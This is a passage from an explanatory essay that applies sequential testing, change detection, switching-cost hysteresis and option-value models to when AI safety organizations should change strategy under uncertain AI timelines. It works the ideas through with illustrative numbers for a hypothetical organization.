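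With this signal, the rule needs about three readings on average and makes the wrong choice about 6% of the time. A plan with a fixed number of readings would need five to be as accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with the same error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

The two error rates don't have to be equal. In the running example the late error is twice as bad, so the leaders might accept only a 5% chance of missing a short world. The lower boundary then falls to 1/18. Two net "slow" readings give 1/16, which is still above the boundary, so the leaders would need three to settle on the long-build programme. They would still need only two net "fast" readings to switch.

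Wald's rule ignores both p and what the leaders lose by waiting for another reading. They can partly correct for this by recalculating Raiffa and Schlaifer's limit on the value of evidence after each reading. If p starts at 0.30, two net "fast" readings raise it to 0.87, and perfect information is then worth only 0.51. If the leaders would lose more than that by waiting another quarter, they should stop gathering evidence, whatever else they might learn. The two readings' combined likelihood ratio of 16 is too high if they share a flaw, as successive estimates of coding uplift by the same method probably do.

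### Noticing a change of pace

Wald's test suits a question with one fixed answer. But the pace of AI progress can change while the leaders are collecting evidence, as it did in 2024, and they want to notice soon without reacting to every odd reading. Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. E. S. Page proposed a simple method for it in 1954. Applied here, the leaders keep a score, adding 1 for each "fast" reading and subtracting 1 for each "slow" one, but never letting it fall below zero. When the score reaches a chosen level, they take it as a sign that progress has sped up. The floor at zero stops a long run of "slow" readings from hiding a recent change.

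Suppose now that the chance of a "fast" reading is 0.2 before the pace changes and 0.8 afterwards. With quarterly readings, and a score of zero when the change happens, the averages are:

| Alarm level | Time until a false alarm if nothing changes | Delay after a real change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 7.5 years | 8 months |
| 3 | 34 years | 13 months |

A higher level gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. A level of 3 looks too slow for an organization whose near-term programme takes up to two years, because more than a third of the three-year plan would pass before anyone acted. At a level of 1, staff would respond to a false alarm almost every year.

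Albert Shiryaev's version, from the 1960s, starts with a probability that the change happens in any given period. The leaders update the probability that it has already happened and raise the alarm when that probability passes a threshold, which depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a period of delay. This fits better with the rest of the leaders' reasoning but, unlike Page's score, requires them to say in advance how likely a change is.

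### Reassurance and late answers

Some research can't change the decision. Suppose the leaders, at p = 0.30, survey a group of experts who nearly always call progress fast. The experts answer "fast" with probability 0.90 in the short world and 0.85 in the later one. A "fast" result raises p to 0.31 and a "slow" one lowers it to 0.22. The organization keeps its long-build programme in both cases, so the survey is worth nothing for this decision, although everyone may feel better informed. Before paying for a study, the leaders should write down which result would make them switch. If nobody can name one, they shouldn't commission the study for this decision. They might still commission it to influence governments, since Levin points out that credible forecasts have drawn the attention of governments that weren't thinking about AI at all.

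The opposite problem is evidence that could change the choice but is never used. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* lists common explanations for why institutions, including some that set up forecasting operations and then closed them, make so little use of forecasting. One is that powerful people dislike having a track record. Another is that forecasts estimate whether Y will happen, while leaders want to know whether to do X. The break-even credence helps with the second problem because it turns "should we switch?" into "is p above 1/3?", which forecasters can answer.

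Evidence can also come too late to be of much use. Suppose the uplift reading arrives 18 months into the three-year plan. Switching then would raise the payoff in the short world only from 2 to 4, because the staff would have too little time left. In the later world, it would interrupt the long-build programme and lower the payoff from 8 to 6. The reading would then be worth 0.24 × 2 − 0.14 × 2 = 0.20, compared with 1.36 at the start. Even perfect information would be worth only 0.60, less than half what the unreliable reading was worth 18 months earlier.

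Evidence must therefore arrive by the last date on which a switch would still do much good, which may be well before transformative AI. *Timelines to what?* argues for forecasting when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than what AI will be able to do. Forecasts of those decisions are also more useful for setting this deadline.

Working on a hard question now can be worthwhile even if AI may soon make the research far easier. In the discussion of *Which questions can't we punt?*, one participant considers strategy work with a 50% chance that more than 100 times as much of it gets done later, which would make today's effort unnecessary. In the other half of cases, hardly any extra work gets done, perhaps because the company with the best AI doesn't use it for this, or because people need the answer sooner than they expected. Given these odds, working on the question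 now would keep about half its value. For timelines research, it seems more likely that little extra work would get done in time, since an organization's leaders need the answer before AI is good enough to find it.

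## Setting separate thresholds for switching and switching back

The break-even credence of 1/3 leaves out the switching cost, which is what an organization loses by changing strategy, whichever programme turns out better. At p = 0.38, the near-term programme leads by only 0.56. An organization already running the long-build programme should therefore keep it if the switching cost is above 0.56, even though it would choose the near-term programme if it were starting from nothing.

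### What a switch costs

Suppose the hypothetical organization closes its fellowship scheme and moves everyone to company policy work. Staff who have run a fellowship for four years know which applicants do well and which supervisors to trust, but little of that helps them draft safety procedures for an AI company. Some will leave because they joined to do the old work, and the organization will have to recruit in a field where it isn't known. It will also have to either break its promises to fellows, universities and funders or spend time keeping them.

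The search for new work also takes time. Elmore describes people who drop a project that might not peak until 2029, then spend "a few precious months" looking for a faster one. Elmore thinks the faster project is usually worse, since otherwise they would already have been doing it, and probably achieves less even over the same period. The old project would have done some good every year before its peak.

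Leaders can add up these losses in staff-months. The organization has 720 staff-months in its three-year plan, and at the break-even credence either programme is worth 6, so 1 unit corresponds to 120 staff-months, or half a year's work by everyone. This is one way a switch could cost that much, with illustrative numbers:

| Loss | Estimate | Staff-months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the new work | Three people for two months | 6 |
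| Low output while learning | The 15 people who stay work at half their usual output for eight months | 60 |
| Departures and hiring | Five people leave, and replacing each one loses six months of work | 30 |
| Promises to partners | Two people spend six months finishing what the organization promised | 12 |
| Promises to funders | A funder withdraws a grant that paid for one post for a year | 12 |
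| Total | | 120 |

The leaders have to keep these losses separate from the payoff table to avoid counting them twice. If they estimated the near-term programme's payoff of 10 by assuming their present staff would learn the job from scratch, that figure already includes the slow months.

Past spending shouldn't affect either threshold, because the money that went into the fellowship's curriculum is gone whatever the leaders decide. The thresholds should instead account for what it would cost to rebuild the fellowship if they came back to it.

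### Evidence from scientists who change direction

The estimate of 120 staff-months is a guess, but economists have studied what it takes to redirect researchers. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly lets scientists propose their own topics but also runs competitions on topics it chooses, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each competition awards about $2–3 million. Scientists who work on something else have to decide whether the chance of a grant is worth the trouble of switching.

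Myers used a text-matching algorithm to score how similar each scientist's past publications were to the aims of each competition, then looked at who applied. The data covered about 20 million scientist-competition pairs. If money and similarity both make scientists more likely to apply, the ratio of the two effects gives the price of changing direction, which is the extra award money that would offset a given drop in similarity. Large awards also attract rivals, which would make scientists look less interested in money than they are, so Myers estimated how much competition each scientist should have expected and corrected for it.

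It took a lot of money to get scientists to change direction. In the study's appendix, Myers reports that they give one standard deviation of similarity about the same weight as a fourfold rise in expected grant funding. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the amount at an extra $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small". The appendix illustrates the size of the change with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses all fall within one standard deviation of the team's average next project.

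Myers also states the result in dollars in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), where a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), give the result as an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that 10% more expected funding shifts a scientist's direction by about 1%. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to past work affects applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

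These figures are hard to apply to an AI safety organization. They measure how much money would persuade a scientist to move, including compensation for disliking the new topic, rather than how much work would be lost in the move. An organization's leaders can assign people to new work without paying them millions, though those who dislike it enough will leave. Biomedical scientists may also have to replace laboratory equipment, a single piece of which often costs more than $100,000, while a policy team needs very little equipment. On the other hand, running fellowships and advising AI companies differ much more than two vaccine trials do.

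*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. It found that impact fell steeply as the distance grew, including when researchers moved into work on COVID-19. The COVID-19 moves resemble a switch in AI safety more closely than ordinary changes of topic do, because the researchers were responding to an emergency.

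The penalty may partly reflect how the study measured impact and distance. A reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer could explain some of the pattern, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Safety organizations have another reason for caution about the finding, because a policy that one company adopts may do a lot of good without anyone citing it.

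Both studies suggest that leaders who expect a smooth transition are too optimistic. Neither supports a particular number for the running example. Switching may also bring gains to weigh against its cost. Myers found that the targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra expense. A new programme might likewise attract better applicants than the old one.

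### Deriving the two thresholds

Suppose each switch costs 1 unit, in either direction. The near-term programme's advantage is 12p − 4, as before. An organization running the long-build programme should switch only if that advantage is greater than the cost:

12p − 4 > 1, which gives p > 5/12, or about 0.417

For an organization running the near-term programme, the advantage of moving is 4 − 12p, so it should switch back only if:

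4 − 12p > 1, which gives p < 3/12, or 0.25

An organization should keep its present strategy when p is in the zone of inaction, between 0.25 and 0.417. Two otherwise identical organizations with p = 0.35 could be running opposite programmes, and both would be right to continue. Kokotajlo's March estimate of 0.28 and the lowest November forecast, 0.35, both fall inside the zone. Ord's 0.10 and the expert panel's estimate of under 0.20 fall below it, so an organization that accepts either estimate should leave the near-term programme despite the switching cost.

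With E and L again as the costs of the early and late errors, and c as the cost of a switch, the thresholds for any table are:

Switch to the near-term programme above (E + c)/(E + L)

Switch to the long-build programme below (E − c)/(E + L)

The switching cost can differ by direction. Delaney claims that people can move from short-timeline work to long-timeline work more easily than the reverse. If moving to the near-term programme costs 1.5 and moving to the long-build programme costs 0.5, the thresholds for those moves are 0.458 and 0.292 respectively. The zone between them is as wide as before but higher, so the organization leaves near-term work more readily and returns to it less readily.

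Myers gives conflicting accounts of whether changes in what grant winners study last. In the 2019 article, Myers wrote that the changes faded after four to five years, which suggests that the winners kept enough of their old expertise to go back. In the 2024 slides, Myers answered "yes" to whether redirections persist. The accounts might differ because a four-year change could count as persistent over one grant but temporary over a career. In either case, the change would last long enough for an organization with a three-year plan.

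### Running two rules along the same evidence

As the forecasts came out, the organization's credence fell from 0.45 to 0.27 and then rose to 0.60. The table assumes it started in the near-term programme and compares two rules. Under the first, it always runs whichever programme is ahead, so it switches in either direction at 1/3. Under the second, it leaves the near-term programme only if its credence falls to 0.25 and returns only if its credence rises to 0.417. The last two columns repeat the comparison with a slightly deeper dip in December 2025.

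| Date | p | One threshold | Two thresholds | p with a deeper dip | Two thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 0.45 | Near-term | Near-term | 0.45 | Near-term |
| December 2025 | 0.27 | Long-build | Near-term | 0.22 | Long-build |
| April 2026 | 0.35 | Near-term | Near-term | 0.35 | Long-build |
| August 2026 | 0.38 | Near-term | Near-term | 0.38 | Long-build |
| November 2026 | 0.60 | Near-term | Near-term | 0.60 | Near-term |

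With one threshold, the organization switches twice in four months and ends up where it started. This is whipsaw, repeated switching in response to evidence that reverses. The two switches lose 2 units, a full year of everyone's work. At p = 0.27, the long-build programme is better by 0.76 units over a three-year plan, so following it for four months gains about 0.08. Even if p had stayed at 0.27 for all three years, the gain of 0.76 would have been smaller than the loss from one switch. The organization avoids both switches if it uses two thresholds.

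In the deeper dip, the long-build programme leads by 1.36 at 0.22. That is more than the cost of a switch, so the organization switches to it under the two-threshold rule too. It stays with that programme at 0.35 and 0.38 and switches back only in November, seven months later than it would have with one threshold.

In April and August the organization has the same credence in both versions of the story but runs a different programme. The only difference is that its credence dipped five percentage points further in one version before recovering. Economists call this hysteresis. The present strategy depends on past evidence, so reversing the evidence does not reverse the switch. This can look inconsistent to outsiders. A board member who joined in August and saw only p = 0.38 could not tell which programme the organization should be running.

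The two-threshold rule does badly in this second version. It also loses 2 units, and the eleven months of long-build work gain less than 0.1 over near-term work because the near-term programme is ahead from April onwards. The single-threshold rule loses the same 2 units but does slightly better because it switches the organization back sooner. Separate thresholds prevent whipsaw only when the evidence reverses before reaching them.

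In December, the leaders made the mistake of comparing the gain with the loss from a single switch, as if they would never switch again. If they had thought there was an even chance of having to switch back, they should have expected to lose 1.5. The lower threshold would then have been (4 − 1.5)/12, or about 0.21, and they would have stayed in the near-term programme at 0.22. This estimate is still rough, because an early return would also reduce the gain from switching.

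### Dixit's model of entry and exit

The economist Avinash Dixit solved a more general version of this problem in 1989, for a firm deciding when to enter a market and when to leave it. The product's price keeps changing, and the firm can't recover what it spent on entering. The textbook advice is to enter when the price covers both running costs and interest on the entry cost, and to leave when it no longer covers the running costs.

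Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms wait to enter a market until the price is well above the textbook entry point, and then endure long periods of losses before they leave. In Dixit's model this can be the best policy, because a firm that enters gives up the chance to see whether the price holds, and a firm that leaves will have to pay the entry cost again if the price recovers.

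In one of Dixit's numerical cases, running the business costs 1 a year, entering costs 4 and leaving is free. The interest rate is 2.5%, and the price has no trend but typically moves by about 10% in a year. These are the thresholds:

| | Enter above | Leave below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook advice | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Best policy when the price keeps changing | 1.47 | 0.77 |

The gap between the thresholds is 0.70, seven times the textbook gap. At a price of 0.80, the firm loses 0.20 a year and is right to stay in the market. If the price rises from 1.20 to 1.50, a firm outside the market will enter, and it will stay when the price falls back to 1.20, even though it wouldn't enter at that price.

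The gap between the two thresholds closes slowly as the entry cost falls. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) shows that when costs are small, the width of the gap grows with the cube root of the cost. This helps explain why hysteresis matters even for decisions that are only slightly irreversible.

A rough argument gives the cube root. Suppose the firm waits until the price is a distance h past the point where it would act if switching were free. Being on the wrong side then costs it about h a year. A price that wanders at random, with a typical yearly movement of σ, takes a time proportional to h²/σ² to cover a distance h. The loss from waiting is the yearly loss multiplied by the time, so it is proportional to h³/σ². The firm should act when this loss is about as large as K, the total cost of entering and leaving once. A full calculation for small costs gives:

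h ≈ (¾ × σ² × K)^(1/3)

With Dixit's other numbers unchanged, and a zone of width 2h:

| Cost of entering | Textbook width | Approximate best width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.31 |
| 0.0625 | 0.0016 | 0.16 |

The approximation is a little low in the first row, where the exact width is 0.70. The cost falls by a factor of 64 down the table, but the best zone narrows only by a factor of four. At the lowest cost, the firm should tolerate a zone about 100 times as wide as the textbook one.

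The thresholds of 0.25 and 0.417 come from the simpler calculation, in which the gap between them is proportional to the cost of switching. If a switch cost only an eighth of a unit, the thresholds would be 0.323 and 0.344, and an ordinary forecast update could move p past both. Leaders who expect p to keep moving should leave a much wider gap than that. How much wider depends on what evidence they expect and when, which also determines whether they should act now or wait.

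Dixit's numbers don't transfer directly to credences about AI timelines. Unlike a price, which can fluctuate indefinitely, a credence that transformative AI will arrive by a given date has to end at 0 or 1, and the time left to benefit from a switch keeps shrinking. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, makes a related criticism of the early models. It argues that because they assumed a fixed random process for the price, policy conclusions drawn from them could be misleading if firms look ahead.

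Hysteresis doesn't always favour staying. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm that funds research with unpredictable results. As in Dixit's model, the firm should be slow to start, but it may do best to abandon the research quickly when the prospects worsen, sometimes while the project still has a positive expected profit. Founding a research field involves some of the same uncertainty, so leaders can't use Dixit's model to justify continuing every long-build programme.

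### Telling a justified zone from reluctance

An organization that keeps its strategy because switching is costly looks the same from outside as one whose leaders simply dislike change. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the leaders can say what value of p would make them switch, and whether that value changes with the cost of switching.

These are the thresholds for the running example at several costs:

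| Cost of each switch | Switch to long-build below | Switch to near-term above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 4 | Never | 0.667 |

Suppose an organization in the long-build programme has p = 0.38 and says it is staying because a switch would cost 1 unit. If a funder then offers to pay for the transition and this halves the cost, the upper threshold falls to 0.375, so the organization should switch, though only just. If its leaders then find a new reason to stay, the cost was probably not their reason before.

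Offers like this seem to be rare in science generally. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, and was surprised that major funders pay almost nothing explicitly towards such changes. A funder that wanted AI safety organizations to respond faster to evidence could cover the eight months of low output in the earlier table, which make up half of the total cost.

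The thresholds should also move apart as a plan nears its end. Halfway through the three years, a switch can gain or lose at most about half as much, but the switching cost stays the same. If the loss from each error halves, the thresholds become (2 − 1)/6 and (2 + 1)/6, or 0.17 and 0.50. An organization at 0.45 would have switched at the start of its plan but should now stay. When it draws up a new three-year plan, the original thresholds apply again.

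Leaders can also mislead themselves by overestimating the cost of switching. If they put it at 3 when it is really 1, the thresholds become 0.08 and 0.58, and little evidence will be strong enough to make them switch. They can check the estimate against what happened the last time the organization closed a programme or lost several staff at once. They can also ask people who would gain from the switch for their own estimate, since those who would lose their projects have a reason to aim high.

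### Whether a good strategy would need revising

Elmore's objection to fragile plans applies whatever thresholds an organization chooses, because no switching rule can make a plan less fragile. Michael Dickens, replying to Elmore, adds that forecasting will never give anyone much confidence about how AI will go, so a plan has to work even if the forecast behind it is wrong.

A sturdier programme reduces the need to switch. Suppose the organization could run a programme worth 7 in the short world and 6.5 in the later one. Leaders who knew the date would never choose it, because one of the specialised programmes would always be better. But if the organization is already running it and switching costs 1, it should move to the near-term programme only if its credence in the short world rises above 0.64, and to the long-build programme only if that credence falls below 0.08. All the credences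 in both versions of the path fall between those values. At p = 1/3, this programme is also worth 6.7, compared with 6 for either of the others.

The objection is weaker where specialised work is much better than general work. Another commenter on Elmore's post gives the example of people who want to influence one US political party. If transformative AI arrives before January 2029, they should know Republicans. If it arrives later, Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency, and contacts among them could matter more. Someone equally close to both parties might have little influence with either, so it could be better to specialise and accept that a large change in the evidence may require a difficult switch.

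An organization that was running the long-build programme at p = 0.38 and reached 0.60 after METR's report would gain 3.2 from the new strategy and lose 1 by switching. Needing to switch once doesn't show that the long-build programme was a bad choice when p was 0.20. But if p falls below 0.25 and rises above 0.417 more than once within a couple of years, the leaders should suspect that they are overreacting to news, and should check their record of credences before they close another programme.

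## Deciding whether to act now or wait

The threshold of 0.417 applies to a choice between switching now and never switching. Most leaders can also keep the present programme for now and decide again when they know more. Suppose the invented organization is running its long-build programme, p is 0.45, and its next useful reading of coding uplift is a year away. Switching now is better than never switching, because 0.45 is above the threshold, but waiting for the reading could be better than either.

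### Option value

Economists first studied this choice as a problem about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked how uncertainty should affect a decision to develop a natural area when the development is irreversible. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) describes a simple version in which an owner can develop the land now or wait one period, by which time the benefits of developing and preserving it will be clear.

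Suppose that development will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, and that preservation is worth 4. The usual shortcut is to compare the averages, 5 and 4, and value the land at 5. But an owner who waits can develop if the answer is 10 and preserve if it is 0, which is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 on average. The difference of 2 is the option value of waiting. In general it is:

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

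E stands for expected value. The difference is never negative, since an owner who learns the answer can always ignore it. Fisher says generations of analysts, himself included, used the shortcut anyway. This kind of option value requires uncertainty, a choice that is hard to undo and, as the OECD points out, a chance to learn in the meantime.

The same reasoning applies to business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm should therefore wait, although it should build now if it would have no later chance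 to.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a paper he published in its final form in 1983, explains where a gain like this $86 comes from. If the price rises, the firm builds under either plan, and waiting costs it about $27, which is a year's sales less a year's interest on the $800. If the price falls, the firm that built at once loses $200 and the firm that waited loses nothing:

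0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 27 ≈ 86

Only the bad outcome gives the firm a reason to wait. If the higher price were $250 instead of $150, building now would be worth $800 and waiting would be worth $886, so the firm should still wait, and by the same margin. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, explains that the profits after good news arrives cancel out of the comparison, because the firm collects them whether it enters now or later. Bernanke's rule is therefore to commit now only if:

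cost of delay > chance that new evidence reveals a mistake × expected size of the mistake

### Switching now or in a year

The invented organization's leaders can apply this rule directly. Assume that payoffs accrue evenly over the three years, that a switch still costs 1 unit and that the signal is still right 80% of the time. All these numbers are illustrative. Switching now and keeping to it is worth:

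0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 − 1 = 5.70

If the leaders wait, they first get a year of long-build work. Three years of it would be worth 5.30, so one year is worth 1.77. Then the reading arrives:

| Reading after one year | Chance | New p | Best course for the last two years | Its value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0.47 | 0.77 | Switch | 4.73 |
| Slow | 0.53 | 0.17 | Stay | 4.65 |

1.77 + 0.47 × 4.73 + 0.53 × 4.65 = 6.46

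Waiting is better by 0.76. In Bernanke's terms, a year's delay loses 0.47, which is one year of the near-term programme's lead. But there is a 53% chance of a "slow" reading, in which case leaders who had already switched would have wasted 1 unit on switching and would lose another 1.31 by running the worse programme for two years. The expected loss from switching now is 0.53 × 2.31 = 1.22, well above the loss from delay. The amount of good the near-term programme would do after a "fast" reading doesn't affect the choice, because the organization would be running it by then under either plan.

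To find the new threshold, the leaders write both values in terms of p:

Switch now: 3 + 6p

Wait a year: 7.27 − 1.8p

These are equal at p = 0.547, so the threshold for acting at once rises from 0.417 to about 0.55. The same calculation for an organization in the near-term programme lowers its threshold for leaving from 0.25 to about 0.18. The prospect of one good reading in a year more than doubles the width of the zone of inaction. At the credence of 0.60 that the leaders reached after METR's report, switching now is still worth more than waiting (6.60 against 6.19).

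### How this differs from the value of information

Value of information belongs to a piece of evidence, and option value belongs to a course of action. Staying put for a year is worth more than its payoff as a fixed plan, because the leaders can still change course. At p = 0.45:

- If the signal were available today, the leaders could expect 7.27 instead of 5.70. The information would be worth 1.57.
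- If they waited a year and then ignored the signal, they would get 5.30. Using it raises this to 6.46, so the option value of waiting is 1.16.
- Without the signal, waiting would have cost them 0.40 (5.70 − 5.30). The net gain from waiting is 1.16 − 0.40 = 0.76.

Economists have called both the 1.16 and the 0.76 "option value". The 1.16 is the measure used in the environmental literature, and the 0.76 is the one used in the investment literature. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, describes the first as the value of learning for someone who has waited and the second as the net value of waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the first also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The two measures are equivalent only if waiting would be the better choice even without learning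 anything, though Fisher argued that they were formally equivalent. An organization deciding whether to act now needs the net value of waiting, because the other measure leaves out what is lost by delaying.

### What a deadline does

If the reading arrives later, the delay costs more and the leaders have less time to use what they learn. Both changes favour acting now:

| Reading arrives after | Cost of delay | Expected mistake avoided | Value of waiting | Threshold for switching now |
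| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.23 | 1.40 | 6.86 | 0.63 |
| 1 year | 0.47 | 1.22 | 6.46 | 0.55 |
| 18 months | 0.70 | 1.05 | 6.05 | 0.49 |
| 2 years | 0.93 | 0.88 | 5.64 | 0.44 |

The first three columns of figures are for p = 0.45, where switching now is worth 5.70 throughout. With a two-year wait, the organization should switch now, but only narrowly, because p is just above the threshold of 0.44. That threshold is close to the 0.417 that applies when there is no signal. The signal is as reliable as before, but the closing window removes most of the reason to wait for it.

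The best-known result about waiting comes from a model with no deadline. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published 1986), McDonald and Siegel studied a firm that can put off a project forever while the project's value moves at random. They found that, on quite ordinary assumptions, the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. An organization that copied this rule would switch strategy only when the benefits were far above break-even.

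McDonald and Siegel also let the opportunity become worthless without warning, which is closer to the position of near-term safety work. They showed that a yearly chance λ of this happening has the same effect as adding λ to the interest rate r. If the project's value has no trend and a yearly variance of σ², the required ratio of benefits to cost is ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the positive solution of:

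½ × σ² × ε × (ε − 1) = r + λ

With r = 0.02 and σ² = 0.02, which is a typical movement of about 14% a year, the results are:

| Yearly chance that the opportunity disappears | Benefits ÷ cost needed to act |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 4% (Ord's distribution, until 2031) | 1.5 |
| 11% (Kokotajlo's in March, until January 2029) | 1.3 |

The interest rate and variance suit an investment better than a safety programme, so only the direction of the result carries over, not the exact ratios. In the running example, the near-term programme's lead has to be 2.6 times the switching cost if the signal is a year away, and 1.3 times if it is two years away. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a firm whose project has a known final date should accept any benefit above the cost once that date arrives.

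The assumption that payoffs accrue evenly also makes waiting look better than it is, because it gives the organization the full three years even in the short world. If AI in that world is instead equally likely to arrive at any point in the three years, and work counts only until it arrives, then AI arrives before the reading in a third of the short-world cases. The plan to wait is then worth 4.31 in the short world instead of 5.47, and 5.94 overall at p = 0.45. It still beats switching now, but by 0.24 instead of 0.76, and the threshold falls from 0.55 to 0.48. The threshold would fall further if the leaders allowed for the time their staff would need to become useful to a company. Even Ord, whose median is 2038, told Wiblin (2026) in July that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

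### Which direction is easier to reverse

McDonald and Siegel open with a plan to build a canal through the Everglades, which would do permanent damage if carried out but could still be carried out later if postponed. AI safety organizations have no option that safe, because switching may lose them a network that took years to build and waiting may lose them their chance to influence AI companies. The case for waiting depends on which loss is harder to repair.

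Delaney thinks the second is, because someone who works on short timelines first can plan a new strategy if there turns out to be more time. The 5.70 for switching now leaves this out, since it assumes the organization never switches back. Suppose instead that it can return to the long-build programme after a "slow" reading and pick up where it left off:

| Cost of switching back | Value of switching now at p = 0.45 | Threshold for switching now |
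| --- | --- | --- |
| No return possible | 5.70 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 6.13 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 6.39 | 0.46 |

Waiting is worth 6.46 in every row. If Delaney is right that the organization would lose little by switching back, it should switch sooner. But even if switching back lost it nothing, the threshold would stay above 0.417, because after a "slow" reading the organization would have given up 1 unit on the first switch for only one year of near-term work. If switching back loses 1 unit, the threshold doesn't change, because a "slow" reading lowers a p of about 0.55 only to 0.23, where going back for two years would gain less than that unit.

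The reply to Delaney is that serial and compounding work can't be made up later, which Delaney concedes for community building. In the table, the organization "picks up where it left off", which a fellowship network probably couldn't do after a year without staff. Suppose such a gap lowers the value of the last two years of long-build work in the later world from 5.33 to 4. With a return cost of 0.5, going back after a "slow" reading is then worth 3.05, less than the 3.35 from carrying on with near-term work. The leaders would never use the option to return, so it is worth nothing and the threshold goes back up to 0.55.

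The two sides therefore disagree about how hard it would be to return to a programme and how much of it would survive a gap. Both vary between programmes. Ord was unsure in 2014 how early serial work has to start, and noted that the examples in the business literature seemed to span a couple of years at most, which suggests that a research pipeline can survive a short pause. He also observed that movements grow quickly until they have reached the people who are easiest to recruit, and then level off. A pause does the most harm when it delays that growth past the date when the organization needs the people, so a movement that would have levelled off well before then can lose a year without much harm.

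AI might also finish some of the slow work. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that research with a distant payoff keeps its value on short timelines. A commenter on the post adds that people starting long-term research for AI agents to complete in a couple of years should have somewhat different priorities than if they were doing it all by hand. If help from AI agents raised the long-build programme's payoff in the short world from 2 to 4, its late error would shrink from 8 to 6, and the threshold would rise from 0.417 to 0.50 before any allowance for waiting. The argument applies much better to research than to fellowships, since AI agents can't supply years of trust between people. It also depends on who controls the agents. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview with Ajeya Cotra, AI companies plan to redirect AI labour to safety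 at the critical time, but none has committed to a particular share.

### When the uncertainty does not resolve

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns against waiting for certainty. This fits Bernanke's model, in which investors benefit from delaying only if they will learn something while they wait, so uncertainty that isn't likely to shrink soon gives them no reason to delay.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it won't make the leaders certain. In the example, a usable reading would move p from 0.45 to either 0.77 or 0.17. Without a reading, waiting is worth 0.40 less than switching now, and getting a reading adds 1.16 to the value of waiting. Waiting is therefore better than switching now if the chance of getting a usable reading is above 0.40/1.16, or about 35%.

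Recent experience suggests that evidence will arrive but may not resolve much of the uncertainty about timelines. Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the past year, but that another large shift in opinion was under way by the time he published it. An organization that waited for the first shift and acted on it would soon have faced the opposite evidence. The signal in the example is wrong 20% of the time, which allows for some reversals, but leaders who have watched expert opinion reverse within months might reasonably assume a higher error rate.

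The organization could also end up waiting forever. If it draws up a new three-year plan every year and p is still 0.45, waiting another year will come out ahead each time. Neither reading in the example would leave p at 0.45, so if p hasn't moved after a year, the signal was weaker than the leaders assumed. They should then lower their estimate of how informative the next signal will be, which moves the threshold back towards 0.417. They can reduce the risk of waiting forever by writing down at the start which reading they are waiting for, when it is due and what they will do if it doesn't come.

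### Waiting for a final warning

A funder might hope to keep money in reserve until AGI is obviously close. Cook and Corlouer included this possibility in their 2022 model of spending on AI safety. In their "fire alarm" scenario, the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and spends part of its remaining money before then. These are the results, measured by the model's objective, the discounted probability that AGI goes well:

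| Final warning | Share of money spent after it | Gain over no warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 10% | 36% |
| One year | 20% | 56% |

These figures come from a model that assumes the funder recognizes the warning. Cook and Corlouer allow for some doubt about the warning by letting the funder spend only part of its money, but they don't model false alarms. If the funder had only a 50% chance of recognizing a six-month warning, the gain could be at most 18%, and false alarms would reduce it further. The inputs are also rough estimates by Cook, who says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". His 90% range for the length of the warning, if one comes, is one month to two years.

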